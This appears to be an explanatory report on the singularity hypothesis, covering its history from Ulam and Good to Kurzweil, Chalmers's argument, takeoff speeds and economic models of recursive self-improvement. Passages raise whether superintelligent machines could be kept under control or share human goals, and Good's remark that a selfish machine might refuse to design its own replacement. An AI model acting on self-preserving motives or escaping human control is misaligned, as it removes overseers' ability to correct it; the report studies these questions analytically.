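# The technological singularity: how likely it is, whether machines would share human goals, and whether humans could follow or join them

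## What does the singularity hypothesis claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines take over the improvement of machine intelligence and technological change escapes human control. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving machines will bring about a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument is that designing machines takes intelligence, so if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design an even better one, which can do the same. An intelligence explosion is a series in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor.

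Academics paid the idea little attention for most of its history. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that it had mainly been discussed in internet forums, popular books and workshops, and he suspected that scholars had avoided it because it seemed speculative. He argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would justify careful thought, because one could end disease and poverty or end the human race.

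### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" is older than the hypothesis. In mathematics, it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam wrote only one sentence about this, without giving a date or mentioning intelligent machines.

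In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could match the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress far faster than in any science before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he gave odds against it.

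His better-known statement came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage before this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

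Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word. In his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its entry for *Singularity*. It also quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said that von Neumann had been thinking of technological progress in general, whereas he himself saw the root cause as the creation of something smarter than humans.

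A decade after the column, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described four routes to that result: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady trend in hardware. Because another writer had teased AI enthusiasts for having promised success within thirty years for the past thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile and doubted that anyone could meet it, since such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

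The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing and other technologies, and expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He pictures the singularity as a merger of people with their machines. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date given | Standing in October 2026 |
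|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machine-led explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, more probable than not | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | By 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Open |
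| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | Before 2100, with a probability above one half | Open |

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who went on to found a research institute on its dangers, later withdrew his forecast and the extrapolation of hardware trends behind it. Chalmers considered such extrapolation a poor guide in general, because he thought the main obstacle to AI had always been finding the right algorithms. The missed dates are good evidence against forecasting from processor speeds. They are much weaker evidence against Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a date.

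### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when a technology will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves, for example, would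 require playing as well as it does. The third school, that of the intelligence explosion, includes Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so using technology to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

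Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim by predicting what superhuman minds will do. The forecast also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should depart from the old trend once fast machines are doing the research. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, since anyone who thinks the aftermath is wholly unpredictable has no grounds for expecting intelligence to keep rising all the way to superintelligence. Vinge's 1993 essay mostly avoids these conflicts because he used the hardware trend to date the event and offered only analogies for what would follow.

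Some people still use the word "singularity" more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way and described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. Someone could accept this claim about accelerating change while rejecting the idea that machines will design a succession of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers uses the word only for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, and this report uses "singularity hypothesis" in the same sense.

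### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted to put the case in a form in which an opponent would have to say exactly which step fails. He begins with three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

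1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

These premises imply that superintelligence will exist before too long, if there are no defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the whole sequence could take several hundred years without refuting his argument. He was especially cautious about the first step, human-level AI, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

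A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers includes disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, so a nuclear war or a worldwide ban on the research would count. A discovery that intelligence cannot rise far above the human level would not be a defeater, because it would mean that the capacity never existed and that one of the premises is false. Chalmers defines the term narrowly because, if it covered anything that might prevent a singularity, he would be concluding little more than that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

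He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because people who reach human level by training a system can then improve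 the learning algorithm and train for longer.

Chalmers argues for amplification by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. If each system can build a successor more intelligent than itself by a fixed proportion, a long enough chain of systems reaches any given level of intelligence. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The proof depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

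### Where the sceptics get off

Most older philosophical critics of AI deny the equivalence premise or something close to it. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the premise does not require a conventional computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits unusual quantum processes, and if so, engineers might one day exploit the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that a perfect emulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.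 The remaining critics believe that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for their view but does not regard the question as settled.

To reject the extension premise, a critic has to hold either that nothing can be much more intelligent than a human, or that humans can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Either would be a remarkable coincidence, and fewer critics reject this premise than any other in the argument.

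The amplification premise is the part of the argument most open to challenge. The proportionality thesis fails if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, with each gain half the previous one. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow, so no superintelligence appears. Chalmers replies that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This example covers only one step, and the dispute is about whether later steps would be as easy as the first.

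Some critics object to the term "intelligence" because they doubt that it names one measurable thing. Chalmers shows that the argument does not need the term. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. Whether such a link exists is then an open question for each ability. For example, an explosion in programming skill might improve scientific ability without increasing wisdom.

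A last group can accept all three premises but expect a defeater to prevent the singularity. Chalmers thinks this is the most likely way for the hypothesis to fail, and he considers lack of will a more probable defeater than disaster. When he raised the possibility of prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first. Vinge had made the same argument about all governments. The machines might also be unwilling. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

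### Takeoff, and whether anything has to become infinite

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours, days or months, and people have no time to respond. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and institutions can adapt during it. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff and wrote of the world entering a post-human era within a month or two, or a day or two. Chalmers's "within decades" is compatible with either.

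Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued the point at length, though both expected very fast change in the end. Yudkowsky thought it would come suddenly, from a single project whose system improved itself, while Hanson thought it would be more gradual and spread across many projects. A hard takeoff is distinct from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that succeed them, although this dispute can make the two look the same. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a large enough leap before self-improvement had properly begun.

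A singularity in the mathematical sense would mean infinite growth in finite time, and even the hardest takeoff falls short of that. The idea of infinite growth comes from the speed explosion, in which machines design faster machines in less and less time. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that the computers themselves start doing the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years.

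Physics rules out infinite progress, as Chalmers accepts, because energy and signal speed are finite. But his conclusion requires only enough progress to put machines as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice, and he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. A process that ran for 50 generations and then stopped would satisfy the hypothesis. Speed alone might not be enough, however. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of experience, would ever reach a human insight.

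Knowing whether an intelligence explosion will happen would tell us little about what it would mean for people. Good's condition about docility raises the question of whether the machines would share human goals, because a system could be superb at design and still pursue a goal its makers never intended. Vinge's black hole raises a second question, whether people could still understand what such machines were doing. They might fail to understand even a benevolent one. A third question is what place would be left for humans. Chalmers devotes the last part of his paper to one proposal for joining the machines, called uploading, which would transfer a person's mind to a computer by copying the structure of the brain. He asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

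## How could self-improvement become a runaway process?

Self-improvement becomes a runaway process only if each round speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off such a process, and they have needed more and more research effort to keep progress going. Machines can become faster, more numerous or more intelligent, and each kind of gain affects the next round differently.

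### The speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky reduced it to a few lines in 1996. In this argument, every design cycle takes two years as the designers experience them, but each takes half as much calendar time as the one before, so the infinite series of cycles ends after four calendar years.

The total time is finite even if each cycle shortens by less than half. If the first cycle takes T years and each later cycle takes a constant fraction q of the time of the one before, with q below one, the series ends after T/(1 − q) years. With T = 2 and q = 0.9, so that each cycle is a tenth shorter than the last, it ends after 20 years. The AI researcher Hutter (2012) pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather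 than the slowdown that people usually expect.

The argument requires every part of the cycle to keep getting shorter. In the original series, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes. Fast designers could do two subjective years of thinking in two minutes, but a factory could not make the new chips in that time. If manufacturing always took one month of each cycle, the series would have no finite sum, and the doublings would settle at one a month. Computers would still become about 4,000 times faster every year, but this growth would be exponential, with no end point.

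### Why intelligence is a separate source of growth

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse. Hutter explains the difference by considering what speeds up. If extra computing power speeds up a whole simulated world, its inhabitants make the same decisions sooner and notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the surroundings speed up, an inhabitant receives more information before each action but has less time to think about it. If only the inhabitant speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better, though there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. An AI scientist that thinks 30 times faster while its experiments run at their old pace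 is in this last position.

How much extra speed helps also depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that a small computer can find, so a faster computer plays the same perfect game in less time. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no practical computer can find it by searching every line of play to the end, so a faster machine that searches further will usually play better. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, but still thinks they differ, since humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

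Growth in speed and growth in intelligence are most powerful together. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two subjective years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would fit into four calendar years. In this example, greater intelligence takes the machines beyond human ability, and greater speed lets that happen within a few years.

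### Why Good's argument needs the proportionality thesis

Good's argument implies a series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, but not how large each improvement will be. The proportionality thesis addresses this by assuming that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence. Without that assumption, each machine could improve on the last while the whole series stayed close to the human level.

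The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this possibility against Chalmers, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already excludes such a series, because he defines each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed minimum. This answers the formal objection, but the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next machine. Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis to argue that each gain will reach the minimum.

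Chalmers's argument would work if just one class of systems could keep producing improved members of the same class for perhaps 100 generations. The thesis does not have to hold for every possible system, or all the way to infinity. He also notes that a system with much less general ability than a human could start the process, provided it was good enough at designing its successor.

Whether intelligence appears to explode also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Hutter gives an example of the opposite problem, in which rescaling creates an apparent explosion. If a chess program's intelligence, I, is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, the program can improve steadily until it reaches 1 without any explosion. If the score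 is instead reported as 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity, although the program's play hardly changes in the final stretch. A claim that intelligence has exploded therefore means little until someone says what the units measure.

The proportionality thesis also leaves out how long each improvement takes. If each machine is 10% better than its designer and every design takes a year, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If each design takes longer than the last, growth slows even though every step is as large as the thesis requires.

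### The growth model

Economists already had such a model for technology in general, and several groups have applied it to AI. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) introduces it with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers will take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers will take four and a half months. The number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows.

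If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three papers and one and a half months, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The whole series ends after eight months. Improvements become harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

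The general model replaces papers with a software level, A, which covers everything that makes an AI system better apart from the hardware, including its algorithms and training methods. One measure of A is how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings of A, or about one every nine months. Human researchers with growing supplies of chips achieved most of this improvement.

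The model then has one equation:

growth rate of A = c × A^s

The growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent s is positive if better software speeds up research by more than rising difficulty slows it down. Each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. Three cases that all start with a doubling time of 12 months show how much growth depends on s.

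| | s = +0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| End of the infinite series | 7.7 years | None | None |

When s is positive, the equation gives infinite growth in finite time, as in the speed explosion. When s is negative, growth slows but never stops. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, although with s at −0.2 the software level still rises roughly as the fifth power of time. The three cases look similar at first. Three doublings take about 32 months in the accelerating case and 42 months in the slowing one, and errors in measuring software progress could easily hide that difference. An observer might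 need several more doublings to tell which case applied.

### What determines s

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a case in which AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the AI software (A) then doubles the amount of thinking that goes into research, but it doesn't double the pace, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and the computing power for their experiments doesn't increase. Davidson and Houlden represent these two effects by the exponents λ and α, with typical values of 0.6 and 0.5. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^(λα), which at those values is an increase of only about 23%.

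In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having each researcher think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast. Extra speed helps more because a faster researcher does not duplicate a colleague's work. Both together make progress about 15 times as fast. This is a single jump when AI systems first take over the research, and it would happen even if s were negative. The sign of s determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

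The opposing force is rising difficulty. Each doubling of A makes further proportional gains 2^β times as hard. The difference between the two exponents is s = λα − β. Their ratio is r = λα/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since β is positive, r is above 1 exactly when s is above 0. With λα at 0.3, a β of 0.1 gives the accelerating case in the table and an r of 3, while a β of 0.5 gives the slowing case and an r of 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's median guess for r is 1.2, which puts s at only about +0.05 for the same λα.

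The pace of acceleration depends on more than r. In Eth and Davidson's version, the pace of research rises in direct proportion to the amount of AI labour, so an r of 3 makes each doubling take 63% as long as the last. With Davidson and Houlden's typical values, the same r makes each doubling take 87% as long as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues generalize the model by tracing every route through which better software leads to more software progress. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect later research directly, by making new discoveries easier or harder, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI researchers. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of all the routes. Suppose the direct route has a strength of 0.6. If a 1% gain in algorithms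 makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1%, the indirect route adds 0.5, for a total of 1.1. Growth accelerates when the total is above 1, and s is the total minus 1.

They use this condition to criticize Good's argument. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, as he wrote, but an intelligence explosion would not "unquestionably" follow, because diminishing returns or a scarce input could keep the total below 1. Even replacing every human researcher with a machine would not be enough. They roughly calculate that the feedback is still too weak for AI progress to accelerate without growing inputs from outside.

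Some of the disagreement about self-improvement is over words. In a research note about the same paper, METR (2026), a research organization that measures the capabilities of AI systems, pointed out that some people speak of recursive self-improvement whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others use the term only when growth becomes faster than exponential, or when the process no longer needs people. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true without being a reason to expect an explosion. METR considers the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain one in its model.

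### Software, chip design and chip production

The models described so far hold the supply of chips fixed, but AI systems could also improve hardware. Forethought, the research organization that published Davidson and Houlden's work, distinguished three feedback loops in its 2025 work on kinds of intelligence explosion. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. In the chip-design loop, they design chips that do more computing. In the chip-production loop, they produce more chips by automating the factories and equipment that make them.

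The loops have very different delays. A developer can copy improved software onto existing machines almost at once, so the main delay is training a new system, which can take months. Eth and Davidson argue that training time need not stop an explosion, since better algorithms also shorten training. A new chip design must be manufactured and installed before any AI system can run on it, which adds months even if the design work takes no time. Expanding production is slower still, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Robots might shorten these delays, but faster thinking would not speed up the setting of concrete or the delivery of machine tools.

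Because of these delays, a software explosion would be the most sudden kind and leave institutions the least time to respond. The slower hardware loops could matter more in the long run. If software improvements on a fixed set of chips began to run out, a growing supply of better chips would let researchers run more AI systems and try larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also include the wider economy, where more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. So a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself could be part of a larger process that does accelerate.

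### How an explosion could be real and still stop

No real process would follow the equation to infinity. Software can only improve so much, since no program could get expert performance out of a pocket calculator. For hardware, Hutter distinguishes two kinds of explosion, each with its own limit. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until they are as efficient as physics allows. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers until the accessible matter runs out. People are making computers both faster and more numerous. Hutter thinks today's machines are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would still transform the world.

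Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to the growth model by lowering r by a constant amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, roughly a billionfold improvement. Each doubling then lowers r by 0.04, so r falls to 1 after five doublings. Progress stops accelerating at that point, when software is 32 times better than at the start and most of the possible gains are still to come. If the first doubling takes a month and λα is 0.3, the first 10 doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over nine months, and the first 20 take about 26 months. The fast start matters more in this example than the acceleration, because progress at its fastest is barely a tenth faster than at the start.

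Hutter considered an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI systems take over AI research. They start from the gap between the computing needed to train an AI system and the much smaller amount a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, then estimate how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. They admit that this involves a good deal of guesswork. Hutter gave no estimate of his own, so we cannot use his doubt to find an error in theirs.

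Intelligence may have an upper limit, however fast machines become. Hutter had earlier helped to define intelligence formally as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, measured from zero to one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest score, so real machines could approach that score but never reach it. On this scale intelligence could never become infinite, but it might still rise far beyond the human level if humans are near the bottom. If humans are already near the top, machines would differ from people mainly in speed and information, and people could follow what they were doing by watching a recording in slow motion. Hutter thought it unlikely that humans are so close to the maximum, but he could not rule it out.

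## Would difficulty and physical limits stop it?

Physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, and the time it takes to build factories would slow any explosion that depended on new chips, but neither would prevent one. An explosion on a fixed supply of chips would probably be impossible if the difficulty of improving AI software rose faster than better software added research capacity, or if AI researchers could not make progress without more computing power for their experiments. Nobody yet has the data to settle whether either is true.

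In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate: the claim is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He argues that defenders of the hypothesis have not given enough evidence to make such growth credible, but he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible.

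### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad points out that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim starts out so improbable that a few suggestive considerations cannot make it likely. He compares it with a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. He cites a United Nations projection that levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

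Chalmers needs much less growth than Bostrom. He allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so a doubling every two years would be fast enough for him. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose that each round of self-improvement takes a fixed time and adds the square of the current level. A system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. The level is still finite after any number of rounds. It could become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shrank towards zero length quickly enough, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. An enormous rise is therefore possible without Bostrom's infinity, but those who predict one have to show that the growth would last.

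Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It therefore cannot show that the proportionality thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If Chalmers restates the example in terms of design ability alone, as his argument allows, he has to explain why the gap between Turing and an average person was small and say whether Turing's machines could design anything at all.

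These objections hold against the example, but they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false. Economists have since replaced the thesis with a quantity they can try to measure, the returns to research effort (r).

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy discoveries are made first, and the ones that remain are harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Machines might be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that they would still face the harder problems that remain.

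*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of research productivity. It treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, productivity must fall in proportion. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) took this figure from an earlier version of the study. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace.

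This result doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it against one. Chip density doubled every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35% a year, roughly five times the growth in research effort. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 5. If machine researchers multiplied in step with chip density, they would more than keep up with the rising difficulty. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, also questioned treating exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, so it was hardly surprising that the next doubling took far more people than the first. The estimate of r covers only research, however, not the factories that make the chips.

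The same figures bear on Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth. Bostrom calculates the rate at which intelligence rises by dividing optimization power, the design effort going into a system, by recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that machines doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Constant effort would have produced ever larger gains, so recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I, where I is the level of intelligence. If the machine later supplies the effort itself, in proportion to I, the rate rises as I² and growth is hyperbolic.

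Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since chip research needed 18 times as much by 2014. He also objects that computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, even though the number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold. The first objection changes little, because on Bloom and colleagues' figures the effort needed for each extra unit of density still fell steeply. The rate of change would rise as about I^1.8 instead of I², and growth would still be hyperbolic. Thorstad therefore has to rely on the second objection, which depends on how one measures intelligence.

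Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, train systems on larger collections of text, or run them on more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns. He also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. Thorstad answers that this restates the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence that such an insight exists.

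In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument from difficulty. They argued that Kurzweil's timetable required scientific understanding of the brain to accelerate massively. They expected progress to slow instead, because each closer look at the brain reveals more variation and leaves more to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch.

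The complexity brake applies mainly to the first of those routes. Cannon (2011) pointed out in a reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. Developers have since made more progress by building from scratch. Without a detailed theory of the brain, they trained language models on large amounts of text, and the models learned to write programs and solve mathematical problems. Allen and Greaves also thought a singularity might one day occur, and argued only that it would take longer.

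Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, considered the possibility that difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence a designer is aiming for. Doubling the designer's intelligence would then raise the level it could reach by a factor of only about 1.4. A machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so the process would stop almost at once and an intelligence explosion would be impossible. But Naam assumed the square and did not measure it. The exponent also depends on how intelligence is measured, and nobody has a scale that can show a machine is twice as intelligent as a team.

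### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

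Other researchers have studied narrower fields with longer records. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r from computer chess in 2024. Ho and Whitfill estimated it for several fields, including language models and computer vision, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research organization Epoch AI. Tadepalli compares the published results.

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
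|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

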